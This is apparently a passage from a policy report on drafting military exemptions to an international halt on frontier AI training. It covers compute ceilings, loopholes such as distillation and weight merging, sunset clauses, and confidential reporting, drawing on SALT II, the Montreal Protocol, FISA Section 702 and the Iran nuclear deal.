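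| Consecutive runs of 10^23 FLOP | Total FLOP | Comparable amount | Time with 800 chips | Time with 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^23 | High estimate for DeepSeek-R1's post-training | 3.7 days | 7 hours |
| 10 | 10^24 | The draft's limit for a new model | 37 days | 2.9 days |
| 30 | 3 × 10^24 | All the training of DeepSeek-V3 | 110 days | 8.8 days |
| 2,500 | 2.5 × 10^26 | Grok 4's reinforcement learning | 25 years | 2 years |

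Reinforcement learning would take two to eight times as long because it uses chips less efficiently. Even so, within about ten weeks, a military with 10,000 chips could put as much compute into an old model as DeepSeek put into V3, without exceeding the limit on any single run. Inspectors have to approve each run above 10^22 FLOP and could refuse the later ones, but the text sets no limit on total compute across runs for them to enforce.

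The remedy is again a cumulative limit, here on all post-training since the halt began. The total has to account for merging, because engineers can train ten copies of a model on different tasks and average their weights, which often combines some of what each copy learned. If each copy used 10^23 FLOP, the merged model should count as having received 10^24 FLOP.

The agreement must also specify whether the compute used to generate attempts at training problems counts towards the ceiling. Generating a token takes about two operations per active weight, and training on it takes about six. If a developer generates ten attempts at each problem and trains only on the best one, generation takes 20 operations for every 6 used in training, or 77 per cent of the total. The MIRI draft defines a training run as a process that "optimizes an AI's parameters", and a developer could argue that this excludes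 attempts generated beforehand and stored as a dataset. In this example, a run declared at 10^23 FLOP would have used 4.3 × 10^23 in total.

Distillation is another way around the limit. A new model trained from scratch on an old model's outputs is not an old model, so it would qualify for the higher limit of 10^24 FLOP. A Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents found that military researchers had already trained domestic systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models (Baptista, 2026, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*). An exemption that forbids pre-training would have to forbid this kind of distillation too, or a military could build a new base model and describe it as a compressed version of an old one.

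### The European Union's one-third rule

The EU has also had to decide when a modified model becomes a new one. Its AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that adapts someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The company's duties then cover only the modification.

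This would be a very loose limit for a halt. The table applies it to four models and compares it with the MIRI limit.

| Original model | Training compute (FLOP) | One third | 10^23 FLOP as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10^24 | 10^24 | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 5 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2% |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^26 | 0.02% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10^27 | 3.3 × 10^26 | 0.01% |

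A fine-tuning limit set as a share of the model's original training compute gives the largest allowance to whoever holds the strongest model, which is backwards for a halt. Such a limit suits the EU's purpose, because a small change to a large model rarely justifies new paperwork. Under the EU's rule, DeepSeek-R1 would not have counted as a new model if another company had made it from V3, because the post-training took only about a twentieth of the chip time used to train V3.

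The rule also doesn't apply to a model's original provider. Any further training by the provider, or on its behalf, is part of the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). If drafters copied this into a defence exemption, the Pentagon could ask OpenAI to keep training an OpenAI model indefinitely. A military that had pre-trained its own model before the halt could also keep training it indefinitely.

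The rule usefully includes a default for missing data. According to Freshfields, if the modifier can't find out or estimate the original compute, the threshold becomes a third of 10^25 FLOP for models that pose systemic risks and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models. A halt would need a similar default because developers often keep their training compute secret. The default should be strict, because otherwise the owner of a small model could gain a larger allowance by losing the records.

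### What inference can add

Even under a strict limit on training, a military can get better results from the same model by running it for longer. When DeepSeek's researchers had R1-Zero answer each competition problem many times and took the most common answer, its score rose from 77.9 to 86.7 per cent. Epoch AI finds that if a model can solve a task with more inference, this is often more efficient than additional reinforcement learning. A government with thousands of chips can use them to run a model for longer on a few important questions.

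Software around the model also improves its results, for example by letting it search files, run programs or divide work among copies. The definitions published by If Anyone Builds It and those in the MIRI draft both exclude methods that don't change a model's parameters, such as prompting. This exclusion protects ordinary users, but militaries could keep improving such software throughout the halt.

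Gains from longer reasoning have a limit, because a fixed model can't solve every problem by trying again. Inference threatens a halt more when its output is used for training. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that its servers generated about 1,850 tokens a second per chip. At that rate, 800 chips would produce about 47 trillion tokens a year, more than three times the 14.8 trillion on which the company pre-trained V3. Much of this text would be repetitive or wrong, but a military could keep the best of it. It would then have a large training dataset ready if the halt ended or if it chose to break the halt.

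The same chips could run about 30,000 copies of the model at once, each writing 50 tokens a second. A military could use those copies for AI research, having them propose training methods, write the code and test it in small runs that need no approval. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough for this to matter much. But leading laboratories now use AI for a growing share of their research, so a halt that began today could not safely rely on that judgement.

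### Why inference is harder to police

Training leaves more evidence than inference does. Pre-training a large model keeps thousands of chips exchanging data at high speed for weeks and produces a new set of weights. Inference puts much the same load on the chips whether a model is planning supply routes or designing a better training algorithm. An inspector could tell these uses apart only by reading the prompts and answers, which at a military site would contain war plans and intelligence. Scher and colleagues consider it much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than to verify that an existing one is not doing dangerous work. They warn that once a model is dangerous to run, governments need controls on inference too, and that these would be more invasive.

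AI companies already monitor inference, for example to detect users who want help with biological weapons. They can do this because they operate the models and can read the conversations. But a military running a copy of the weights on its own network would have to monitor itself.

The physical difference between training and inference is also shrinking. The MIRI draft would use slow connections between chips to rule out training. This works well against pre-training but less well against reinforcement learning, where the machines that generate attempts need little contact with those that update the weights. In 2025 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, using attempts generated by computers scattered across the internet. A military could likewise generate attempts in an "inference-only" hall and send them to a small training cluster elsewhere.

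Drafters could close part of this gap by forbidding the use of an exempt model's outputs as training data unless the military declares them and counts the compute that produced them. Inspectors would check the datasets at the training site, where the draft already gives them access to the data for larger runs. The check would miss smaller runs, and it would not stop research findings from leaving the hall, because a better algorithm may be short enough for an engineer to memorise. A cap on research chips would slow the research, although the military would decide which work counts as research.

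### SALT II and new types of missile

SALT II, a 1979 US–Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear arms, tried to draw a similar line between improving an existing weapon and building a new one. President Carter and the Soviet leader Brezhnev signed it in Vienna on 18 June. In January 1980, after Soviet troops had entered Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate to delay its consideration of the treaty, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. The Senate never approved it, but each government said it would respect the treaty's limits as long as the other did.

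Article IV, paragraph 9, of the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, reproduced by the American Presidency Project, banned the testing and deployment of new types of intercontinental missile, meaning any type that neither side had flight-tested by 1 May 1979. Each side could make one exception, for a light missile. Under an agreed statement attached to the treaty, a missile was new if it differed from the tested types in its number of stages or type of propellant, or by more than 5 per cent in length, largest diameter, launch weight or throw-weight (the weight of the warheads and other equipment it can deliver).

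The fixed date was a strength because, if each version had only needed to be within 5 per cent of the one before, fifteen upgrades could have doubled a missile's throw-weight. A cumulative limit on post-training follows the same principle by measuring every change from the model as it stood when the halt began.

The measurements were less well chosen. They covered features that the other side could estimate from test flights but left out accuracy and mobility, so a country could fit a much better guidance system to an old missile without it counting as a new type. A list of a model's visible features would fail in the same way. DeepSeek-R1 has the same architecture and number of weights as V3, so the two would count as the same model, even though R1's score on the mathematics competition was about five times higher. An AI agreement would have to count the compute spent on the changes and,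 ideally, test the resulting model.

### The dispute over the SS-25

The Soviet Union used its one exception for a missile that NATO called the SS-24. In February 1983 it began testing another, the SS-25, and described it as a modernised SS-13, a solid-fuel missile from the 1960s. The SS-13 stood in a fixed silo, while the SS-25 travelled on a truck, which made it much harder to find and destroy.

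The Reagan administration called the SS-25 a "probable violation" in January 1984 and a violation a year later, mainly because it judged that the missile's throw-weight was more than 5 per cent greater than that of the older SS-13. The Soviets replied that the Americans had underestimated the SS-13's throw-weight. Neither side could easily prove its case, because the Americans had incomplete data from SS-13 tests years earlier and the Soviet military encrypted much of the data that the SS-25 transmitted in flight.

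Soviet figures later supported the American position. In the data exchanged for the START I treaty, the SS-13 had a throw-weight of 600 kilograms and the SS-25 had 1,000, an increase of two-thirds. By then the Soviet Union had deployed 288 SS-25s. Reagan had announced in May 1986 that the United States would no longer be bound by the SALT limits, and cited the SS-25 among his reasons.

A military that wanted a new model under a halt could follow the Soviet example and present it as an upgrade of an old one. The parties would then argue about the old model's size and training, which only its owner might know. To prevent this, each military should register its exempt base models before the halt begins, with their training compute and a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights. A fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file but reveals nothing about its contents. If a military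 later claimed that a model descended from a registered one, inspectors could ask for the original weights, check them against the fingerprint and rerun parts of the declared training.

SALT II also had a rule for equipment with two possible uses. Under the text reproduced by the National Academies, once a country had developed and tested one launcher for intercontinental missiles, every launcher of that type counted as an intercontinental missile launcher. A similar rule would help with inference halls. If a military used one hall of a declared design for training, every hall of that design would count towards its training limit. The military would then risk losing all its inference capacity of that type by misusing a single site.

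## Putting an end date on the exemption

Limits on compute and pre-training slow an exempt military's AI development, but the military can keep improving its models for as long as the exemption lasts. A sunset clause sets a date for the exemption to end.

If nobody acts, an end date on the exemption makes the halt stricter, whereas an end date on the halt itself makes training legal again. The MIRI draft gives the United States and China a veto each, so its council might often fail to act, and any end date would then take effect by default.

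New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, shows that limits with an end date can lapse without either side having to withdraw. From February 2011 it capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads for ten years, with one possible extension of up to five. The two governments used the extension in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, the governments did not agree on a successor, and the limits ended on 5 February 2026.

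Scher and colleagues want their halt to last until developers can build superintelligence safely, which could take decades. A military exemption without an end date could last just as long.

### How much the length matters

By the rough estimate used earlier, a military held to the old compute limit but free to improve its methods threefold a year would make 41 to 44 per cent of the progress that the halt forbids. If the exemption ends partway through the halt and the military's research stops, that share falls in proportion to the time cut from the exemption. The table assumes a ten-year halt and a fixed allowance of 10^25 FLOP a year.

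| Length of the exemption | What 10^25 FLOP is worth by the end, in today's FLOP | Leakage over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 × 10^25 | 4% |
| 2 years | 9 × 10^25 | 8–9% |
| 5 years | 2.4 × 10^27 | 20–22% |
| 7 years | 2.2 × 10^28 | 28–31% |
| 10 years | 5.9 × 10^29 | 41–44% |

After five years, one year's compute allowance would be worth more than twice the compute used to train GPT-6 Astra. The exemption's length would matter much less if the compute ceiling fell as fast as training methods improved.

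A one-year exemption that the parties renew nine times lasts ten years and belongs in the last row, so the renewal rules matter as much as the first end date. Drafters have six main choices.

| Choice | Loose version | Strict version |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each term | Five years | One year |
| Who renews | The exempt state | The other parties |
| Evidence | None | Proof that existing models can't do the job |
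| Quantity | The same after each renewal | Smaller after each renewal |
| Number of renewals | Unlimited | A final date that nobody can extend |
| Models and chips left over | The military keeps both and may go on training | No further training, and the chips leave the site |

### Finke's comparison of exit conditions

Finke gives the most direct analysis of end dates for an AI agreement, comparing conditions for relaxing or ending the halt itself. Finke doesn't discuss military exemptions, so a drafter has to work out which conclusions apply to them.

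Finke judges each condition by four standards. Accuracy is how well the condition reflects whether the risks of AI have fallen, and verifiability is how easily the parties can agree that it has been met. Sovereignty is how much freedom it leaves each government. Precedent is how well similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

| Condition for relaxing the halt | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
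|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that the parties specify later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

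A fixed date is easy to verify, but it may arrive while AI is as dangerous as before. Finke also warns that developers who expect the halt to end would spend the last months preparing to expand, and that the date would give lobbyists something to focus on.

Finke recommends a five-year halt, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for resuming development. The conditions would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and disruption to society. If the parties couldn't agree on them, they could extend the halt by two years or end it. A state could withdraw after extraordinary events by giving four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken. The other members would then have time to respond if a country outside the agreement started building one.

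The high rating for verifiability also applies to an exemption. The low rating for accuracy matters less, because a military loses some useful models if an exemption ends too early, whereas dangerous training resumes if a halt does.

A military about to lose its exemption tries to finish as much as possible beforehand, whereas a company waiting for a halt to end saves its effort for afterwards. The lobbying problem is the same, except that the lobbyists are defence ministries and their contractors.

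The five-year term makes sense for a halt, because a longer halt gives researchers more time to make AI safe, but not for an exemption, because each extra year adds leakage. If both have end dates, the exemption should end first, because a military still training when the halt expired would have a head start on every civilian developer.

A state that lost a renewal vote could also use the withdrawal clause to leave the whole halt four months after giving notice, so every vote would be held under that threat. The agreement should at least specify that a refused renewal doesn't count as an extraordinary event.

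### Four precedents

Governments have often put end dates on permissions and limits in security matters. The four cases below had very different results.

| Case | What expired | Quantity | Did the permission shrink? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian rocket solvent, 2007–15 | The permission, each year | 150 tonnes, then 75 | Yes, by half | Ended on schedule |
| US nuclear tests, 1992–96 | The permission, once | Up to 15 tests | Fixed total | Nobody used it |
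| US foreign surveillance, since 2008 | The permission, every few years | No cap | No, use nearly tripled from 2017 to 2025 | Lapsed in June 2026, but collection continues |
| Iran nuclear deal, 2015–25 | The limits, one by one | 5,060 operating centrifuges for ten years, among other limits | No, it was due to grow | Broke down before most of the dates |

### Rocket solvents under the Montreal Protocol

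The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a treaty against chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It ended most production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in developed countries at the start of 1996, but a country could apply for an essential-use exemption. The use had to be necessary for health or safety or critical for society, and have no feasible alternative. The criteria published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) also required the user to take all economically feasible steps to reduce the amount of the chemical. New production was allowed only if existing stocks were insufficient.

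The Russian aerospace industry's use of the solvent CFC-113 fell from 241 tonnes in 2001 to 160 in 2006, according to UNEP's *Decision XVIII/8*, which approved the amount for 2007. Each year the treaty's expert panel reviewed Russia's case and the parties decided how much to allow.

| Year | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tonnes of CFC-113 | 150 | 140 | 130 | 120 | 100 | 100 | 95 | 85 | 75 |

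The parties approved 995 tonnes over the nine years. The amount never rose, and it stayed level only once.

The yearly review gave the other governments repeated chances to press for alternatives. Under UNEP's *Decision XIX/14*, Russia could have its 130 tonnes for 2009 only if the panel found no substitute that the industry could adopt by then. Russia also agreed to let a small group of foreign experts visit and examine how it used the solvent. By 2009 it was following a timetable worked out with the panel's chemicals committee, according to UNEP's *Decision XXI/5*. The next year, UNEP's *Decision XXII/5* urged Russia to go faster.

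Russia's CFC exemption got its end date late. In 2011 the parties asked Russia for a final plan with an expected end date, in UNEP's *Decision XXIII/3*. Russia named 2016, according to UNEP's *Decision XXIV/4*, and the parties repeated that date when they approved the last two exempted amounts in UNEP's *Decision XXV/3* and *Decision XXVI/3*. In 2016 a UN official congratulated the parties on the final phase-out of CFCs, according to a UNEP meeting report.

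The review was also lenient. Russia submitted its application for 2007 several weeks late, so the panel couldn't examine it in detail. The parties expressed regret but approved it anyway. An AI agreement should let the exemption lapse if the application is late. Otherwise a military could avoid scrutiny by missing the deadline.

Exemptions of all kinds under the protocol fell from more than 14,000 tonnes in 1996 to 338 in 2015, according to UNEP's *Summary by year of essential use exemptions*. But exempt CFCs rose from 682 tonnes in 2009 to 2,488 in 2010, when the ban began to apply to developing countries and several of them asked for exemptions to make asthma inhalers. Exempt compute could rise similarly if more countries joined a halt.

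The American rocket exemption grew as its end approached. US law (*42 USC 7671c*) allowed limited production of another solvent, methyl chloroform, for essential uses from 2002 until 1 January 2005. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2002) allocated 13.2 tonnes to the Space Shuttle and Titan rocket programmes for 2003. For 2004, the last year, EPA gave the Shuttle programme all the remaining allowances, 141.9 tonnes. This shows how an unused balance can become available all at once just before a deadline. An allowance is only permission to buy, so the figure doesn't prove that anybody built up a stockpile.

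The main difference from AI is that a tonne of solvent does the same harm every year, while better methods let the same amount of compute train more capable models. Russia's allowance halved in eight years, or about 8 per cent a year. If a compute allowance shrank at that rate while training methods became three times as efficient each year, the effective compute it permitted would grow about 3,300-fold over the eight years.

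### The fifteen nuclear tests

In October 1992, Congress attached a limit on nuclear testing to a budget law for energy and water projects. The law banned tests for nine months and then allowed up to 15 before a cut-off on 30 September 1996, with no more than five a year. The United States had conducted six tests in 1992, so the yearly limit was only slightly below its recent rate.

Most of the tests had to involve warheads with new safety features. One test a year could check a weapon's reliability if the president certified that this was vital to national security, and Britain could use one of the tests each year. Before each year's tests, the president had to send Congress a plan and wait 90 days, during which Congress could block it. After the cut-off, the United States could not test unless another country did.

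The United States carried out none of the 15 tests. In July 1993 President Clinton said the existing weapons were safe and reliable and that more tests would undermine efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. He kept the moratorium even after China tested in October. On 24 September 1996, six days before the cut-off, he signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests. The legal ban ended when India tested in May 1998, but the United States did not resume testing.

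The end date helped by giving negotiators a deadline and weapons laboratories a reason to develop substitutes, such as computer simulations, but so did Clinton's desire for a test ban and the data the United States already had from more than 1,000 tests. A military whose AI models were falling behind the best commercial ones would be much less willing to leave its allowance unused.

The law's fixed total is still worth copying. If a total covers the whole exemption, the other parties know in advance the most it can allow, whereas a yearly limit alone starts again with each renewal.

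### Section 702 and its renewals

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a separate court order for each target. Congress enacted it in 2008 with an end date and set a new one in each of its four renewals up to 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025).

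The programme grew through its renewals. It had 129,080 targets in 2017 (HSToday, *ODNI Releases Annual Transparency Report on Use of National Security Authorities*), 291,824 in 2024 and 349,823 in 2025 (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, *Annual Statistical Transparency Report*, 2026).

Some of the growth in scope came from the renewals themselves. In 2024 Congress added drug trafficking to the permitted subjects and required more kinds of companies to help. It also narrowed the programme by banning the collection of messages that merely mention a target and tightening the rules for FBI searches. Searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to FBI figures cited in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (anoni.net community, 2026). The law's supporters and critics both used the renewal deadlines to change it.

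By 2026 the two sides could no longer agree. In April, Congress extended FISA Section 702 by ten days and then by about six weeks, as The Washington Times (2026) reported. The House refused another extension on 11 June, according to EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026), and the law lapsed the next day for the first time since 2008.

The surveillance continued anyway. A special court approves the programme for a year at a time and last did so in March. Under a transition clause, existing orders stay in force until they expire, and companies must still obey them (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal*, 2026). Collection can therefore continue until 17 March 2027, nine months after the law ended (Sledge, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026).

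The Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* pointed out that the programme would not "go dark", contrary to what supporters of renewal had warned before the lapse. Two senior senators also asked the administration to identify other ways of collecting the intelligence and, if necessary, to draft an executive order to fill the gap.

According to *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026), supporters planned in November to revive the surveillance law through the annual defence bill. As of 18 November, Congress had not decided whether to include it. Because Congress passes a defence bill every year, members who oppose the surveillance would find it hard to vote against the whole package. An AI agreement should require a separate vote on each exemption, so that nobody can tie its renewal to the inspectorate's budget.

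A similar transition clause would badly weaken an end date in a halt. If inspectors approved a year-long training run the day before the exemption ended, a military with 800 chips could still perform 10^25 FLOP after that date. The agreement should require all exempt training to stop on the end date, even if it was approved to run longer.

### The staggered dates in the Iran deal

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The limits ended at different times.

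| Limit | Length | Planned end |
|---|---|---|
| UN restrictions on conventional arms sales | 5 years | October 2020 |
| UN restrictions on missile activity | 8 years | October 2023 |
| 5,060 centrifuges enriching uranium | 10 years | January 2026 |
| Enrichment to 3.67 per cent, and a stock of 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride | 15 years | January 2031 |
| Monitoring of centrifuge parts | 20 years | January 2036 |
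| Monitoring of uranium ore concentrate | 25 years | January 2041 |

These dates had the opposite effect to an end date on an exemption, because Iran could do more as each limit expired. President Obama acknowledged in 2015 that after about 13 years, the time Iran needed to make enough material for a bomb could shrink almost to zero.

The plan was never fully tested, because the United States left the deal in May 2018, before any of these limits had expired. Iran began to exceed the uranium limits in July 2019. The International Atomic Energy Agency estimated that by June 2025 Iran had about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade.

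The deal also included a rule with a stricter default, known as snapback. If a participant reported a serious breach to the UN Security Council, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. A permanent member could veto that resolution, but not the return of the sanctions.

Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before the power to do so expired. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won only four of the Council's fifteen votes, and the sanctions returned a month after the trigger. Russia and China could not veto the sanctions' return, but they joined Iran in calling the move invalid, and on 18 October Iran declared that the deal's restrictions were over.

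Drafters could reverse the staggering for an exemption, ending permission for large training runs first and then permission for heavy post-training. Inspections of the formerly exempt sites should continue for several years after that, as monitoring in the Iran deal was meant to outlast the limits on enrichment.

### Who should vote, and on what evidence

An end date would do little to limit the exemption if the exempt state could renew it alone. The MIRI council's vetoes would prevent that, but the United States and China would probably trade votes to renew each other's exemptions every year.

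Barring a state from voting on its own exemption would not stop that trade. A better safeguard is to have an expert panel review the exemption before the vote, as in the Montreal Protocol, and allow renewal only if the panel finds it still necessary. The closest equivalent to the protocol's rule on existing stocks would be a rule on existing models. A military would have to name the task, show how well an adapted existing model performs it, and explain why more training would help.

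A vote alone seldom ends an exemption. The parties to the Montreal Protocol approved an amount for Russia in all nine years from 2007 to 2015, and Congress renewed Section 702 for 18 years before it lapsed. Even if each yearly renewal had only a 90 per cent chance of passing, an exemption would have about a one in three chance of surviving ten votes. Drafters should therefore set a final date at the outset and allow the yearly votes to end the exemption sooner. Faced with a fixed date, a government might refuse to join, or might leave as the date approached.

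### Stockpiling before the date

A military has a reason to save its compute allowance for the end of the exemption, because the same compute achieves more as training methods improve. Suppose a two-year exemption permits 2 × 10^25 FLOP in total, with no yearly limit. A military with 10,000 chips could use all of it in the last 58 days. At the threefold rate, that training would be equivalent to about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP with today's methods, more than twice as much as if the military had spread it evenly over the two years.

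The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar incentive when they tested large warheads before their 150-kiloton limit took effect in 1976. An AI agreement can prevent most of the rush by setting a rolling yearly compute limit and having unused compute expire. It should also forbid new runs that can't finish before the end date. Otherwise the military will ask for a short extension to finish a run that is 90% done, and the other parties will find it awkward to refuse.

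Training data that a military's models generate before the exemption's end date is harder to deal with. The agreement could require the military to declare these datasets, but copies are easy to hide.

### Models and chips left over

Ending an exemption can't undo the progress made under it. The weights of a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 take up about 700 gigabytes, which fits on a single drive, so inspectors could never confirm that a military had deleted every copy. A ban on using the model would be almost as hard to check, because running it leaves little evidence. The realistic rule is to let the military keep using its models but forbid any further training of them. This makes the total compute allowed before the end date especially important.

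Chips are easier to control. Under its nuclear deal, Iran put about 13,000 surplus centrifuges in storage under international monitoring, shipped about 11 tonnes of surplus low-enriched uranium to Russia, and filled the core of a reactor at Arak with concrete. After the deal began to fail, Iran could reinstall stored centrifuges and enrich more uranium, but the old reactor core stayed unusable.

Sealing chips in place has the same weakness as storing the centrifuges, because a military could break the seals and resume training at once. Moving the chips to a civilian data centre that only runs existing models would take longer to reverse, and inspectors would notice the transfer. The chips would also keep most of their value, so a government would have less reason to ask for another year. The move has to be complete by the end date, so the parties should decide on each renewal several months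 earlier, with Finke's four months as a reasonable minimum.

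## Reporting confidentially to an international body

Confidential reporting is meant to give governments two facts without making them public: how many chips are in a building and what the military has done with them. Governments need both before they can sensibly vote on renewing an exemption or insist that the chips leave by a set date.

Reporting reduces leakage only by making the other limits enforceable and by giving rivals time to respond. If an exemption had no ceiling, a military could truthfully report 10^27 FLOP every year, and leakage would be as high as if it had reported nothing.

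### What a usable report contains

The MIRI draft already has two reporting duties. One is a register of chips and the connections between them, due within 120 days and updated at least every 90 days. The other is an advance report on each training run above 10^22 FLOP, including an estimate of the operations.

The register lets other parties work out what a military could train, and the run reports show what it plans to train. A yearly ceiling also requires a record of the training it has done. A drafter could combine all three in one report with six parts.

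| Item | What the military reports | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | Each exempt hall and its boundary | Everything outside the hall |
| Chips | Number, type, serial numbers and connections, including idle and broken chips | The weapons or networks they support |
| Operations | A running total since the exemption began | The dates of individual runs |
| Category of work | Pre-training, post-training, generating training data, or inference | The mission and the users |
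| Test results | Pass or fail on agreed tests for dangerous abilities, such as hacking | Prompts, answers and exact scores |
| Changes since the last report | Chips moved or destroyed, base models added, weights sent elsewhere | Reasons for routine changes |

Broken chips should be counted because a military could otherwise report 200 working chips as broken and move them to a hidden site. The MIRI draft treats a broken chip as a working one until the Technical Body certifies its destruction.

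If the military may round its figures to protect secrets, reporting a running total limits how much compute the rounding can hide. Suppose it rounds to the nearest 10^24 FLOP. Each figure can then be off by 5 × 10^23, so twelve separate monthly figures could understate the year's compute by 6 × 10^24 FLOP, more than half of a 10^25 ceiling. If the military reports a running total instead, the other parties can subtract last year's total from this year's, and the result can't be off by more than 10^24 FLOP.

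A military could keep the detailed log of its runs and hand over only a cryptographic fingerprint of it, as with registered base models. If someone later questioned the report, the military would disclose the log, and the fingerprint would show whether it had been changed since. The technical checks would still be needed to test whether the original log was accurate.

Code and data are the most sensitive items requested in the MIRI draft. The draft allows staff to review both at the training site and forbids inspectors to remove storage devices. Under a similar rule for nuclear inspections, a state can already show inspectors sensitive design drawings on its own premises without sending copies to their headquarters.

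### Two versions of the MIRI rule

The two published versions of the MIRI draft differ on who sees a report. In the earlier one, on the website If Anyone Builds It, the international body keeps declared runs secret unless it finds a violation, in which case it gives all parties enough information to judge for themselves. In the later version, by Scher and colleagues, the Technical Body routinely shares information about declared runs with the United States and China so that each can check for itself.

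| | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees an ordinary report | The international body | The Technical Body, the United States and China |
| After a violation | The body informs all parties | Article IV contains no duty to inform the other parties |
| Who approves a run | The body, whose silence for 30 days counts as approval unless it asks for more time | American and Chinese inspectors at the site, in writing |

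If the later rule applied to exempt military work, the United States and China would each receive information about the other's military training. France or India would have to reveal its military training to both countries and would learn nothing about theirs. The Executive Council may invite other parties to its discussions and show them sensitive material, but only if the United States and China agree on whom to invite.

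The later version also doesn't specify how much of each report the Technical Body passes on. If it passed on the training code, one military's better methods would leak to the other leading AI power. The draft partly prevents this by limiting larger runs to approved techniques, but a military exemption might well lift that restriction.

The earlier rule protects secrets better but depends heavily on the body's staff. Other governments would see nothing until the staff found a violation, and could not tell whether the staff had looked hard enough.

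As a compromise, the international body could send every party a one-line result for each exempt state each quarter: within the limits, over the limits, or unable to confirm. It would keep the full report to itself unless something triggered its release.

### When secrecy should end

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has long dealt with this problem. Its standard safeguards agreement for countries without nuclear weapons (INFCIRC/153) lets it share specific information only with its Board of Governors and with staff who need it. The agency may publish summaries if the Board decides to and the countries concerned agree.

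The Board can report a country to the UN Security Council without proving cheating, if the agency "is not able to verify" that no material has gone missing. Under the earlier MIRI rule, the body must first find a violation, so a military could keep its secrets by supplying too little information for the staff to find one.

An AI agreement could name the events that end secrecy:

- a report more than 14 days late
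- a chip count that doesn't match the register or the supplier's records
- a compute estimate above the agreed alarm level
- a failed test for dangerous abilities
- a refusal to open a sealed log
- a transfer of exempt weights to a civilian user or another country

Each event should trigger the release of only the part of the report relevant to it. If a report is late, for example, the parties need to know only that it is late. Release should also be automatic, because the United States and China can veto the Technical Body's decisions.

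The MIRI draft also requires a party that discovers a run above the limits to report and halt it. The run can resume only with the Technical Body's approval. A military is more likely to report an overrun if the penalty is clearly lighter than for one that inspectors find.

Every party should be able to question a report, but unlimited questions would let parties use the system to spy. Governments have found it hard to agree on a limit. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. The talks failed, and the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, the ones that needed inspections. An AI agreement could allow any number of written questions that the body can answer from its own files, and limit only requests to open a sealed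 log.

### Paragraph 14 and submarine fuel

Paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153 is the closest legal model for a confidential military exemption. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids most countries to make nuclear weapons but doesn't forbid them to power submarines with nuclear reactors. The IAEA normally keeps track of all their nuclear material, and paragraph 14 sets out how a country can take some of it out of the agency's sight for a permitted military use:

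1. The country informs the agency of the activity. It must make clear that it hasn't promised to use the material only for peaceful purposes, and that it won't use it for nuclear weapons while safeguards are off.
2. The country and the agency make an arrangement that identifies, as far as possible, the period or circumstances in which safeguards won't apply.
3. Safeguards stop, but only while the material is in that activity. The country keeps the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of unsafeguarded material it holds, and of any exports.
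4. Safeguards apply again as soon as the material returns to peaceful use.

Each arrangement needs the agency's agreement, which the agency must give promptly. That agreement covers only timing, procedures and reporting, and can't involve approving the military activity or learning classified details about it. The agency could therefore reject a poor reporting procedure, but it couldn't object that a country doesn't need submarines.

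Paragraph 14 sets no limit on the quantity and does not specify where the military activity begins. The agency can follow the fuel through the factory if the activity begins when the reactor enters the submarine, but must stop much earlier if it begins at the factory. An AI clause would have to specify when the exemption starts, such as when chips arrive at a hall or when training starts.

### The three submarine programmes in 2026

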